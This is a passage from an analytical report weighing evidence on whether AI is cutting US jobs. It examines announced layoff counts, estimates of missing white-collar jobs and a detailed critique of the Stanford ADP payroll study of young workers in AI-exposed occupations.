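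The spread of AI-attributed cuts beyond technology companies may matter more than the total. In July the firm's chief revenue officer, Andy Challenger, said AI-related cutting had been limited outside the tech sector. By November he was citing insurers and consumer-goods makers that tied AI and automation to long-term plans, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Insurers announced a record 5,711 cuts that month for all reasons. Carbonaro reported that insurance employment had already been falling for 13 months, so those announcements at least came during an actual decline in jobs.

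From January through November 2026, employers attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI, or 21% of the 692,510 they announced. In all of 2025, they attributed 54,836 to AI, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cut Announcement Report* (2026). Total cuts were down 41% from the same months of 2025, largely because the Trump administration's campaign to shrink the federal government added 293,753 cuts to the 2025 total.

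A comparison with 2019 avoids that distortion. Employers announced about 49,000 cuts a month in 2019 and 63,000 a month in 2026. Without the cuts attributed to AI, the 2026 figure would be about 50,000, so AI seems to account for nearly all of the increase. But the layoff rate in government data, which covers employers as a whole, was lower in 2026 than in 2019.

### AI's share of all layoffs

Goldman Sachs economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Challenger's count through October was about 193,000, so the two counts evidently differ somewhat in what they include.

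Goldman's figure covers 42 months and averages about 5,000 layoffs a month, or 0.3% of the roughly 1.6 million monthly layoffs and discharges. The long average understates the recent pace. Challenger's figures for 2026 average about 13,000 a month, or 0.8% of all layoffs, and even the May record would be about 2.4%. These shares are rough because JOLTS counts people who have left their jobs, while announced cuts may happen years later or through voluntary buyouts.

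### What employers say and what they leave out

Employers have reasons to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Andy Challenger said in the July report that mentioning AI can please investors, though it puts off staff and job applicants. Executives who hired too many people in 2021 would presumably also rather attribute layoffs to AI than to their own overhiring.

Amazon's explanations show how hard it can be to classify a job cut as AI-related. In June 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff that he expected AI to reduce the company's corporate workforce over the next few years. In October Amazon announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts, and its message to employees described AI as the most transformative technology since the internet. Two days later, on a call with investors, Jassy attributed the cuts to culture, saying that years of fast growth had left the company with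 too many layers of management. He said the cuts weren't really about money or, for the moment, even about AI.

Jassy's message to employees makes it reasonable to attribute Amazon's 14,000 job cuts to AI, while his remarks on the investor call make it reasonable to call them a restructuring. The choice matters because 14,000 jobs equal about a quarter of Challenger's AI count for 2025. Both statements can be true if Amazon was removing managers it no longer wanted and expected AI to make replacing them unnecessary. AI would then partly explain why the jobs weren't refilled, even if it didn't cause the cuts.

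AI can also lead to job cuts without doing the work of the people dismissed. Andy Challenger argued in April, in a remark Lichtenberg quoted, that even where AI isn't taking over jobs, the money that paid for them is going to AI. A company that dismisses 1,000 people to pay for data centers has cut jobs because of AI, but this isn't evidence that AI can do their work. Amodei's forecast depends on AI being able to do such work. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports a sensible standard from Challenger and the labor-data firm Lightcast, that an employer's plan should name the work AI changes.

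Employers also make some cuts because of AI without saying so. Some keep quiet to avoid upsetting staff, and Andy Challenger expects companies to become more guarded as regulation takes shape. Work that disappears without a layoff is a bigger omission. Lichtenberg points out that Goldman's 208,000 excludes hiring freezes, vacancies that employers never advertise and teams that shrink as people leave.

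As of June, Goldman estimated from a model that AI's wider effect was a net drag of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects, more than twice the average number of announced AI layoffs. Over a year, that comes to 132,000 jobs, or less than 0.1% of the labor force. The bank also found that industries using more AI tended to have weaker payroll growth outside manufacturing and higher unemployment, though industries differ in many other ways.

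For layoffs alone, the error is probably too small to change the national picture. If AI were the unreported cause of a large share of layoffs, those for all other reasons would have to have fallen by a similar amount to keep the total so low. Missing hires can't be checked this way, because companies don't announce jobs they decide not to create. Announced cuts therefore probably overstate how many existing workers AI has replaced and miss most of its effect on people looking for work.

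Low layoffs in 2026 also don't rule out a large increase later. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Briggs's finding that companies have historically waited for downturns to make automation layoffs. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman expects the "low-hire, low-fire" market to last another year. If the historical pattern holds, a jump in unemployment would begin while output was falling, whereas the Davos warning combines high unemployment with strong growth. It would resemble the warning only if growth then recovered strongly and jobs didn't.

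### Jobs building data centers

AI is also creating work, most visibly in construction. Goldman estimates that employment in construction tied to data centers has risen by 319,000 since 2022 relative to the broader construction trend. Lichtenberg had reported an estimate of 212,000 in June. He concludes that AI's biggest measurable effect on hiring so far has come from the hardware. That seems fair, though AI may have had larger effects that are harder to measure.

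Subtracting 208,000 from 319,000 does not show that AI added a net 111,000 jobs, because the two figures measure different things. The 208,000 is a running total of layoffs, and many of those people will have found other work by now. It also omits all the hiring that employers quietly dropped. The 319,000 is an estimate of how many more jobs exist at one time than the trend would predict, and it starts from an earlier date.

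The construction estimate may also overstate the number of new jobs in the economy. If a data center hires an electrician who would otherwise have wired apartments, data-center construction gains one job and the rest of the construction industry loses one. The gap between them widens by two jobs, although total employment is unchanged.

The gains also don't necessarily reach the people who lost out. Goldman sees AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. A laid-off designer in San Francisco can't easily become an electrician in Louisiana, and the electrician's job ends when the building is finished. A data center needs far fewer people to run it than to build it, so employment stays at this scale only if companies keep starting new ones.

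## White-collar employment

*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the nonprofit RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, estimates how many white-collar jobs US employers never created. The United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, but would have had about 33.4 million if employment had stayed on its path from 2005 to 2019 (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The gap is 1.5 million jobs, or 4.5% of the expected number.

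Gina Raimondo, commerce secretary under President Biden, and Eric Holcomb, a former Republican governor of Indiana, founded RAISE US, one of the report's two publishers, to help workers change careers as AI automates more of the economy. It started in June with more than $500 million, and its main corporate partners include Amodei's company, Anthropic, along with Amazon and Microsoft, according to Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*. Anthropic's support is a reason to check how the researchers got their number, though anyone can repeat the calculation because the government publishes employment by industry.

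### Which jobs count as white-collar

Gad Levanon, the institute's chief economist, described an earlier version of the calculation in *Three Million Missing Jobs*. He counts by industry, using three sectors of the payroll survey: information (media, telecommunications and software publishing), financial activities (banks and insurers), and professional and business services (from law firms and consultancies to temporary staffing agencies). Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) put the three sectors' total at 34 million jobs in June, about 22% of all payroll employment.

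The November figure of 31.9 million is about 2 million lower, probably because the researchers defined white-collar work more narrowly. They may have excluded property and rental firms, which the government counts in its financial activities sector. Those firms employ roughly 2.5 million people, slightly more than the difference.

Counting by industry puts some people in the wrong group. Security guards who work for contractors and warehouse workers sent by staffing agencies count as white-collar, but accountants at hospitals don't. If a hospital hires an analyst who would once have joined a consulting firm, the white-collar count is one lower than it would have been, even though the analyst still works in an office.

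Counting jobs by occupation can give a different result from counting them by industry, because an industry total combines a law firm's partners with its filing clerks. Rankings of AI exposure have often placed managers, financial analysts and lawyers above clerical workers such as data-entry staff. Levanon tested such rankings against government employment data, and according to Fast Company Middle East's *AI was supposed to put white-collar professionals at risk*, the professionals aren't the group shrinking fast.

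### How the gap is built

Levanon adds up monthly employment in the three sectors and fits a constant annual growth rate to the months from January 2015 to December 2019, which comes to 1.9%. He then projects employment forward from its actual December 2019 level at that rate and subtracts the projection from actual employment.

Levanon's figures imply about 32.9 million jobs in December 2019. At the expected growth rate of 1.9% a year, that number would have reached about 37 million by early 2026. Actual employment was about 34 million, which is 3 million, or 8%, below the expected number.

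That is twice the gap in the November report, although the same institute worked on both. The two figures probably differ mainly because they use different years for the trend. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reported a third estimate of the gap in February, based on the trend from 2010 to 2019.

| Years used for the trend | Missing jobs | Source |
|---|---|---|
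| 2015–2019 | about 3.0 million | Levanon |
| 2010–2019 | 2.3 million | Axios |
| 2005–2019 | 1.5 million | Irwin and Brown |

Employers did well in every year from 2015 to 2019. Starting in 2005 adds the recession of 2008 and 2009, when office employers cut many jobs, so average growth is slower and the path ends lower. The three estimates also differ somewhat in their dates and probably in which jobs they include. But even as a percentage, the November gap is a little over half of Levanon's, so the narrower definition can't explain most of the difference.

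The result is just as sensitive to the growth rate. If Levanon had used 1.5% a year instead of 1.9%, his gap would be about 2.1 million jobs. At 1% it would be about 1 million, and at 0.5% it would disappear.

The size of the gap also depends on whether the trend adds a fixed number of jobs or a fixed percentage each year. Axios reported that the three sectors added an average of 569,000 jobs a year from 2010 to 2019. Adding that number each year to Levanon's December 2019 level produces the February gap of 2.3 million almost exactly. A fixed percentage produces a larger gap because each year's growth builds on the last. The starting point can also change the result, since Levanon starts from actual employment at the end of 2019, after a decade of expansion, whereas a line fitted through the whole period from 2005 might pass below that level.

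A longer period is safer because it includes bad years as well as good ones, so 1.5 million is a more sensible estimate than 3 million, though it may still be too high. Levanon's path rises by about 700,000 jobs a year by 2026, but the whole US labor force grew by only about 400,000 in the year to November 2026, after correcting for the change in population estimates. To stay on his path, white-collar employers would have had to hire unemployed people or workers from other industries. Before the pandemic, the labor force was growing faster and a long recovery was bringing people back to work.

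Economists have run into this problem before. A few years after the pandemic began, US payrolls were more than five million jobs below their pre-pandemic trend, and many people blamed a shortage of workers. Hobijn and Sahin argued in *Missing Workers and Missing Jobs Since the Pandemic* that this explanation misread the data and that the count of missing jobs was too high.

Levanon's best argument for a lasting change is that the gap keeps widening, whereas he would expect a leftover from the pandemic to narrow as conditions settle. But if growth has slowed for any lasting reason, including an aging population or lower immigration, a projection based on the old rate will rise further above the actual figures every year. The widening gap is therefore good evidence that the disturbance isn't temporary, but it only weakly supports AI as the cause.

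### The measured fall and the estimated gap

White-collar employment fell by about 700,000, or 2%, from its April 2023 peak of 32.6 million, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. This part of the 1.5 million gap is measured, subject to the usual survey errors and revisions, and doesn't depend on any trend. The other 800,000 is the difference between the peak and the 33.4 million jobs on the trend path, so more than half of the gap is growth that the researchers expected but didn't find.

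Even the measured decline is unusual, because these sectors normally shrink only in recessions. According to Axios, they added about 49,000 jobs a month in the decade to April 2023 and have since lost about 19,000 a month. When the decline began is less certain, because Axios dated the peak to November 2022 in February and to April 2023 in June. Employment was probably nearly flat between those dates, so small revisions or differences in definition could move the peak. Either date is too early for generative AI to have started the decline, since OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and few companies had reorganized around such tools by the following spring.

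The researchers don't attribute the whole gap to AI, cautioning that higher interest rates and the unwinding of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. Levanon was more dismissive of overhiring as an explanation in his earlier article. He argued that white-collar employment had only just returned to its trend by late 2022, leaving no excess to unwind, and that information, the sector closest to tech, made up less than a tenth of the gap. By his figures, professional and business services were short about 2 million jobs, financial activities 735,000 and information 246,000.

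Neither argument is strong. The information sector excludes much of the tech industry, because the government classifies firms that design computer systems for clients under professional and business services. Whether employers had hired too many people depends on the trend used for comparison. Employment in late 2022 was close to Levanon's steep trend. The November report's trend reaches 33.4 million in 2026. If that trend rises by more than about 0.7% a year, it was below the actual 32.6 million in April 2023. At 1.2% a year, it would have been about 32.1 million, implying half a million excess jobs at the peak. The longer trend therefore makes the gap smaller and the overhiring explanation more plausible.

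Axios attributes the decline in white-collar employment to a sequence of causes. In its account, companies realized in 2023 that they had overhired and cut back. During 2023 and 2024 they streamlined their work to manage with fewer staff and learned that they could keep trimming. In 2025 and 2026 they either used AI to cut further or held back on hiring because they expected AI would soon let them do so. If that is right, AI is prolonging a decline that began for other reasons, and its share of the decline cannot be isolated by simply subtracting the other causes.

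### Were the missing workers never hired?

The researchers wrote that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place" rather than being laid off. Levanon had similarly described most of the missing jobs as roles that companies never opened or didn't refill when someone left.

Nobody could have been laid off from the 800,000 jobs above the old peak, because those jobs never existed. The other 700,000 did exist, but employment totals can't show whether the people who left them quit, retired or lost their jobs.

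Suppose a consulting firm starts the year with 100 employees. Twelve quit, and the firm lays off three and hires 13, so it ends with 98. Either two more hires or two fewer layoffs would have kept it at 100. Whether low hiring or high layoffs caused the decline depends on how many of each are normal for that firm.

Both hiring and layoffs were below their 2019 rates nationally in 2026, which supports the researchers' explanation. Quartz reported that job listings in professional and business services appeared to have fallen to their lowest level in more than a decade, apart from the worst of the pandemic. However, openings in that sector rose in October 2026.

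But low national layoffs don't rule out a rise in white-collar layoffs. White-collar sectors have been losing about 19,000 jobs a month, while employers nationwide lay off or fire about 1.6 million people a month. Even if every lost white-collar job had been an extra layoff, the national total would have been only about 1% higher, too little to notice. Some people clearly were laid off, since Goldman counted layoffs that companies attributed to AI over nearly the same period. The researchers are probably right that weak hiring explains most of the gap, but their statement is too absolute. A better test would compare current hiring and layoff rates in white-collar sectors with their rates before the pandemic.

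The phrase "missing workers" can also mislead, because the study's figure of 1.5 million is an estimate of missing jobs, not a count of people who looked for office work and failed to find it.

### White-collar payrolls in 2026

Official figures for 2026 show employment in the three sectors moving in different directions. The monthly changes below, in thousands of jobs, come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' October release.

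| Sector | October 2025 | August 2026 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | −6 | −21 | −11 | −1 |
| Financial activities | −5 | −6 | −14 | +7 |
| Professional and business services | −24 | +30 | +8 | +70 |
| Three sectors together | −35 | +3 | −17 | +76 |

Information and finance are the clearest cases of decline. *The job market is healing for everyone—except in the office* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that by April 2026 both had lost jobs every month for more than a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics singled out two areas for losses in January, finance and the federal government. Information lost another 33,000 jobs from August through October. Finance lost 20,000 in August and September, then regained 7,000 in October, a gain the bureau considered too small to be meaningful.

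Employment in professional and business services reached a low in October 2025 and had grown by 269,000 jobs by October 2026. Total payrolls grew by 885,000 over the same year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Payroll employment increased by 885,000 from October 2025 to October 2026*. The sector therefore accounted for about 30% of the total increase, even though the three white-collar sectors combined have only 22% of employment. This recovery is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is steadily eliminating office jobs, especially because two-thirds of the missing jobs Levanon found were in this sector.

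Some of the growth had little to do with office work. Of the 70,000 jobs the sector added in October, 28,000 were in administrative, support and waste services, which include call center workers but also cleaners, security guards and garbage collectors. Temporary staffing agencies, which send people to warehouses as well as offices, accounted for 18,600 of those. Another 33,000 jobs were in professional, scientific and technical services, the part of the sector with the most typical white-collar work, such as law, accounting, engineering and consulting. The remaining 9,000 were in company headquarters and similar management offices.

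The professional, scientific and technical services category also includes computer systems design, so growth at law or engineering firms could hide a decline among programmers. This makes the combined figure a poor guide to the software jobs Amodei cited as evidence at Davos.

The autumn figures are also provisional. Money Tracker Daily shows that in December the bureau lowered its estimates of total job growth in September and October by a combined 78,000. Such revisions usually include changes to individual sectors. A correction of that size would not erase the recovery in professional and business services since October 2025, but it might erase the gain of 76,000 in the three sectors in October alone.

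The decline since the peak seems to have slowed or stopped during 2026. Axios' June figures imply that the three sectors had lost about 700,000 jobs since April 2023, and the November report gives about the same number, though it probably uses a narrower definition. The gap between employment and Levanon's path can still grow when employment is stable or even rising. On that path, professional and business services would add about 475,000 jobs a year, so a gain of 269,000 leaves the sector about 200,000 further behind.

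### What the gap would add to unemployment

If all 1.5 million jobs missing in the November 2026 report corresponded to people who were out of work and looking, the number of unemployed that month would rise from 6.9 million to 8.4 million, and the unemployment rate from 4.0% to about 4.9%. The rate would be about 5.8% with Levanon's figure of 3 million and about 4.5% with the measured fall of 700,000. Reaching the 10% of the Davos warning would take nearly seven times 1.5 million additional unemployed people.

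These are upper limits, because many of the people who would have filled those jobs are probably working elsewhere. The rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs while white-collar employment fell. Health care alone added about 31,000 jobs a month in the year before October 2026, and hospitals employ many accountants, programmers and managers. Others may have retired or gone to graduate school, and some may not be in the country, since the old trend includes the higher immigration of earlier years.

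The unemployment rate among graduates also does not suggest a large group of jobless office workers. In October 2026, 2.6% of people aged 25 and over with a bachelor's degree were unemployed, compared with 3.8% of those who had finished high school but not attended college. However, Guastella (2026), in *What's the truth about the blue-collar job 'boom'?*, reports that another Burning Glass analysis found a shrinking gap in unemployment between people with and without degrees. The figure for people aged 25 and over also excludes most new graduates, who are the most likely to be hurt when companies stop hiring beginners. *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* warns that new graduates could miss the experience they need to advance, and it found that entry-level postings were below their recent average in industries that use AI widely.

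Employment in a major sector can fall sharply without high national unemployment. Axios points out that the United States had 3 million fewer factory jobs in 2006 than in 2000, a drop of 18%, while unemployment in 2006 averaged only 4.6%. White-collar employment has fallen by about 2%, so it could fall much further before the unemployment rate came close to 10%.

Even so, research on the "China shock", the effect of rising Chinese imports on American industry, found that many factory workers who lost their jobs retired early, stayed out of work or took lower-paid jobs. The comparison with office workers isn't exact. Factory closures hit particular towns all at once, whereas a hiring freeze spreads the loss among people who may never know which job they would have had. Also, the 2001 recession started much of the fall in factory work, while white-collar employment has declined during an expansion.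 Axios suggests that a recession could therefore turn the slow decline into a "bloodbath".

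## Payroll records of young workers in AI-exposed jobs

Employment totals for whole industries combine beginners with experienced workers. To see whether beginners are falling behind, researchers need each worker's age and occupation, which payroll companies have. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used such records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* to follow young workers in occupations with different levels of AI exposure.

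The three economists, who work at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, first published the study in August 2025 and revised it in August 2026 with data through June. Their main finding is that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in less-exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The study is probably the closest thing to a direct test of Amodei's forecast about entry-level white-collar jobs.

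### How the study groups workers

The records come from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million US workers. The sample includes only full-time workers under 70 at firms with pay records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which is between 3.5 and 5 million people a month. Keeping the set of firms fixed prevents a company joining or leaving ADP from being mistaken for hiring or firing.

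ADP's researchers match more than 7,000 job titles to official occupation codes. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors then rank the occupations using exposure scores from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. Eloundou's team had an AI model rate how susceptible each task in the O*NET catalogue is to automation by language models, and checked the ratings against human ones. The ranking is split into five groups with about the same number of occupations, but the groups differ greatly in employment because exposed occupations employ more people. The examples below come from the study, and the employment shares, for November 2022, come from a monthly dashboard that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab runs on a similar ADP sample.

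| AI exposure | Examples of occupations | Share of employment |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Housekeepers, plumbers, construction laborers | 6.4% |
| Second lowest | Electricians, nursing assistants, stock clerks | 13.7% |
| Middle | Registered nurses, truck drivers, schoolteachers | 13.9% |
| Second highest | Lawyers, financial analysts, graphic designers | 27.7% |
| Highest | Accountants, software developers, receptionists | 38.3% |

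### Where the 19% comes from

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers who had exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end. If exposed jobs had kept pace with the others, there would have been 110. The difference is 21 jobs out of 110:

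1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 0.19

Employment of young workers in these occupations was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the less-exposed occupations. It fell by 11%, and the rest of the shortfall comes from growth in the less-exposed occupations. The 19% figure therefore doesn't mean that 19% of young people in these occupations lost their jobs.

The calculation can also count the same person twice. A graduate who wanted an office job but became a barista is missing from the exposed group and added to the less-exposed one, because baristas are in the second-lowest exposure group. In November 2022, about 57 of every 100 young workers in the sample had exposed jobs and 43 had other jobs. By June 2026 the numbers were roughly 50.7 and 47.3. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all 4.3 additional workers in less-exposed jobs would have taken exposed ones if employers had been hiring.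 Exposed jobs would then have employed 55, so the loss from this shift would be 8%, although the kept-pace shortfall is still 19%.

The total number of young workers in the sample fell by only 1.9%, but employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11% among people aged 35 to 40.

The shortfall in exposed occupations is about 12 jobs for every 100 young workers, who made up 7.4% of employment in the dashboard's sample. If the same proportions held for all 163.6 million people with jobs in November 2026, about 1.5 million young people would be missing from these occupations. Counting all of them as unemployed would raise the national unemployment rate from 4.0% to about 4.9%. The true effect on unemployment must be smaller, because many of them have other jobs and ADP's clients employ an unusually large share of people in exposed occupations. So even if AI caused the entire shortfall,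 the unemployment rate would be less than half of the 10% in Amodei's Davos warning.

The shortfall was 15% in July 2025 and grew by four percentage points over the next 11 months. That is about 0.4 points a month, compared with an average of nearly 0.5 over the previous 32 months. Rounding could explain the difference, but the shortfall doesn't seem to have grown faster as AI models improved.

### Why the earlier headlines were 13% and 16%

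The first version of the study, in August 2025, became known for a 13% relative decline. The November version, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2025), raised the figure to 16% with data through September. The new 19% figure comes from a different calculation than the first two, so the three figures don't establish a steady rise of three points at a time.

They come from a regression that compares jobs within the same firm in the same month. If a firm employs young accountants and young cleaners and cuts both by 10% after a bad year, the regression shows no relative decline, because exposed and less-exposed jobs shrank equally. If the firm cuts only the accountants by 10%, the regression shows a 10% relative decline. The kept-pace shortfall isn't adjusted in this way, so it also grows when firms that employ mostly accountants shrink and firms that employ mostly cleaners expand, whatever the reason.

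Brynjolfsson and colleagues now prefer the kept-pace figure because it is simple and requires no modeling choices. That is a fair reason, but the older measure has also weakened. The within-firm estimates changed a good deal after the researchers improved how they match occupations to exposure scores and fill in missing job titles. The estimates below are for workers aged 22 to 25, relative to the least exposed group. Both versions use the same rules for choosing firms. The estimates are in log points, which are close to percentages for changes of this size.

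| AI exposure | August 2025 version | August 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | −11.7 | −5.3 |
| Second highest | −10.5 | −12.8 |

The new estimate for the most exposed occupations is less than half the old one and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Looser rules that include smaller firms give a statistically significant decline of 6.8 log points. Under the original headline measure, the estimate for the most exposed jobs would therefore have shrunk over a year in which the reported gap grew.

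The second-highest exposure group now shows a larger decline than the highest. This is also odd, because if AI were the main cause, the most exposed occupations should normally be the worst affected. But the exposure scores are rough, and the two groups differ in many other ways.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the revision, that the sensitivity of these estimates raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused. The within-firm measure isn't clearly better for every purpose, since it would miss the effect if AI made a whole firm stop hiring. But it does more than the kept-pace figure to separate the effects of AI from ordinary problems at particular employers, and its weakening deserves more attention than the 19% headline suggests.

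The timing of the declines also makes it harder to attribute all of them to AI. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, a February 2026 update by the same researchers found that, with the broadest set of controls, the declines became statistically significant only in 2024. The lab thinks earlier declines were probably due to something other than AI. The kept-pace shortfall starts in November 2022, so it includes those earlier declines.

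### Who fell behind

The study doesn't support the idea that AI is eliminating jobs across the economy. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% from November 2022 to June 2026, and by about 4% even in the most exposed occupations. Employment among workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

A regression also compared the most and least exposed occupations separately for each age group. Among 22–25-year-olds, employment grew 18 points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. The difference was about 5 points for people aged 26 to 30, too small to rule out chance, and close to zero for those aged 35 to 40. This pattern is evidence against a general collapse in demand for accountants or programmers, which should have hurt older workers too.

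The gap could still come from a general slowdown in hiring, which would affect 22-year-olds more than 45-year-olds, who usually have jobs already. Exposed jobs also require a degree more often, so more people enter them at 22 or later, and a hiring freeze cuts off a larger share of their young workforce. But the paper also reports a similar gap in occupations that don't require a degree and among 18–21-year-olds. Those results make it less likely that a slowdown explains the whole gap, although the younger group is small and its figures are volatile.

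### Fewer hires, not more departures

The gap opened because hiring fell further in exposed jobs. In the payroll data, a worker's first appearance at a firm counts as a hire, and a worker's disappearance from its payroll counts as a departure. Hiring and departure rates have both fallen since 2022. Among young workers, departures fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed, so layoffs can't explain the gap.

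This fits Amodei's expectation that hiring would fall before layoffs rose, and it helps explain why national unemployment has barely reacted. The San Francisco Fed's *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* summarizes work by Dallas Fed economists, who used the household survey and also found that exposure went with falling employment only among younger workers. This was mainly because fewer people were moving directly into a job from outside the workforce, where they don't count as unemployed. The economists inferred only a slight effect on the national unemployment rate so far.

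Pay has changed much less than employment. The paper found little difference in base pay between more- and less-exposed occupations. Among people who stayed with the same employer, inflation-adjusted pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, but this was true at all ages. Starting pay for young hires showed no clear relationship with exposure.

Stable base pay is weak evidence about whether employers want fewer young workers. Economists would normally expect lower demand for young accountants, for example, to reduce their pay as well as their employment, but starting salaries can take years to adjust. The data also exclude bonuses, overtime and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed occupations.

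### Whether people use AI to replace tasks or to help with them

Exposure scores don't show whether AI replaces junior employees or helps them, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used the Anthropic Economic Index, which classifies conversations with Claude as automation or complementary use. In automation, the user hands Claude a task, such as formatting a document. In complementary use, the user works with Claude, for example by asking it to check a database query or explain a concept.

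The paper compared occupations by how much of each type of AI use they had, measured in standard deviations, a unit for how widely occupations differ. For each additional standard deviation of automation, employment of 22–25-year-olds grew about 10 points less. The difference was about 4 points at ages 26 to 30 and not statistically significant at older ages. Occupations with more complementary use had no such slowdown among the young and slightly faster growth among workers in their forties.

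The authors call this their most direct evidence about how AI might be affecting employment, and AI explains it better than a general slump in office hiring does. But conversations with one company's chatbot are an imperfect record of what happens at work. The main results use the March 2025 edition of the index, which covers only conversations in Claude's consumer application, sorted by Claude itself. General maintenance and repair workers are among the occupations with the most complementary use, perhaps because homeowners ask for advice on repairs. Later editions, which include business use, gave nearly the same result for automation, about 8 points.

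The paper also tested one explanation for why beginners would suffer most. Graduates arrive with textbook knowledge, which AI has learned too, while experienced workers know things they picked up on the job. An AI model scored 7,514 job titles on how much they depend on each kind of knowledge. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in jobs that depend on written knowledge, and experienced workers' employment grew faster in jobs that depend on practice. However, the result for young workers was no longer statistically significant after the analysis accounted for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation.

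Regional data offer some further support. Among young workers in the most exposed occupations, employment fell by about 21% in the West, 13% in the Northeast, 9% in the Midwest and 7% in the South. It fell by about 19% in the states that use Claude most. These places also have many technology companies, which cut back after the pandemic for other reasons. But excluding technology firms reduces the national gap between the most and least exposed occupations only from 19 to 17 points in the 2021 panel. The gap also persists after controls for interest rates and remote work, though exposed occupations were already on a different path before ChatGPT.

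### Missing job titles and missing employers

ADP has no job title for about 30% of the workers in the sample. The study fills these gaps where possible with the worker's most recent known occupation, or the next one if there is no earlier record. Filling in titles this way makes the decline look larger. Employment of young workers in the most exposed group fell by 12% with the filled-in titles, 8% without them, and 7% when only earlier records were used to fill the gaps.

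The paper concludes that its findings don't depend on the method. That is true of their direction, since the less-exposed groups grew in all three versions, but the method changes the size of the fall by a third or more. One possible reason is that later records can fill gaps in 2022 but not in June 2026, because no later records exist yet. The method would then add more people to the start of the period than to the end. This would affect less-exposed jobs as well, so some of the distortion may cancel out in the comparison.

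The choice of firms may matter more. Very few firms in the sample have fewer than ten employees. Manufacturers and wholesalers are overrepresented, while shops, hotels and restaurants are underrepresented. All the firms survived for more than five years, which probably helps explain why their employment grew by 6.3% while national payrolls grew by 3.1%.

A young programmer who joins a two-year-old startup instead of an established company is missing from this sample, although she has a job. The results were similar when firms could enter and leave the data, but that test still includes only ADP's clients. The paper describes jobs shifting to firms outside the sample as a particular concern.

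### What education does to the gap

Accounting for education produces the largest reduction. In every occupation in the least exposed group, at most 35% of workers have a degree, so comparing accountants and programmers with cleaners and construction laborers also compares graduates with people who mostly didn't go to college.

When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations shrinks from 18 points to 9. The margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the data are consistent with no gap or with one as large as before. In the panel of firms that starts in 2021 instead of 2018, the same comparison shrinks the gap from 19 points to 6, and it is no longer statistically significant.

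Which estimate is better depends on what controlling for education removes. If graduates have had a hard time since 2022 for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller estimate is better. If AI is hurting graduates because it does what college taught them, controlling for education also removes part of AI's effect, and the larger estimate is better. The paper presents the two estimates as the ends of a range.

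Separating occupations by their share of graduates doesn't settle whether AI explains the decline in young people's employment. In occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell overall, with only small differences by AI exposure. That looks like a problem for graduates in general. But where fewer than 30% have degrees, employment fell in the most exposed occupations and rose in the least exposed. Education alone can't explain this split, which extended to workers as old as 30.

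### Smaller gaps in national surveys

The household survey is too small to check the study closely. In a typical month it includes between 23 and 48 software developers aged 22 to 25, and its estimate of their number nationwide can jump by 20% from one month to the next.

The Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey is much larger, but its latest data are for 2024. At ADP's clients, employment of 22–25-year-olds grew 13.2 percentage points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed from 2022 to 2024. In the survey, the difference was only about 2 points and might have been zero. The table shows the difference in each broad sector, counting only full-time employees in the survey to match the payroll sample.

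| Sector | ADP sample (points) | National survey (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 |
| Manufacturing, construction and other goods production | −3.7 | +5.7 |
| Trade, transportation and utilities | −10.9 | −4.9 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |
| Leisure and other services | −8.0 | −1.5 |
| All sectors | −13.2 | −1.9 |

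The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where white-collar employment has been weak. The decline there is therefore unlikely to be caused by which firms use ADP. But those sectors employ 34% of the young workers in the ADP sample and only 22% of those in the national survey, so their decline lowers the ADP total more.

The biggest disagreement is over schools, hospitals and government. In the national survey, young people's employment in these sectors rose by 13% in the most exposed occupations and fell by 12% in the least exposed. Some young accountants and office staff may have gone to work for hospitals instead of banks, which would leave them worse off only if those jobs are worse.

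Part of the disagreement may come from new population estimates in the 2024 data, the same kind of change that affected the household survey in January 2026. Simply counting respondents widens the overall gap from 1.9 to 4.2 points, still less than a third of the ADP figure. The surveys therefore support the direction of the study's finding, and its size in some white-collar sectors, but they don't support applying the 19% to young workers nationwide.

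### Tucker's study of government records

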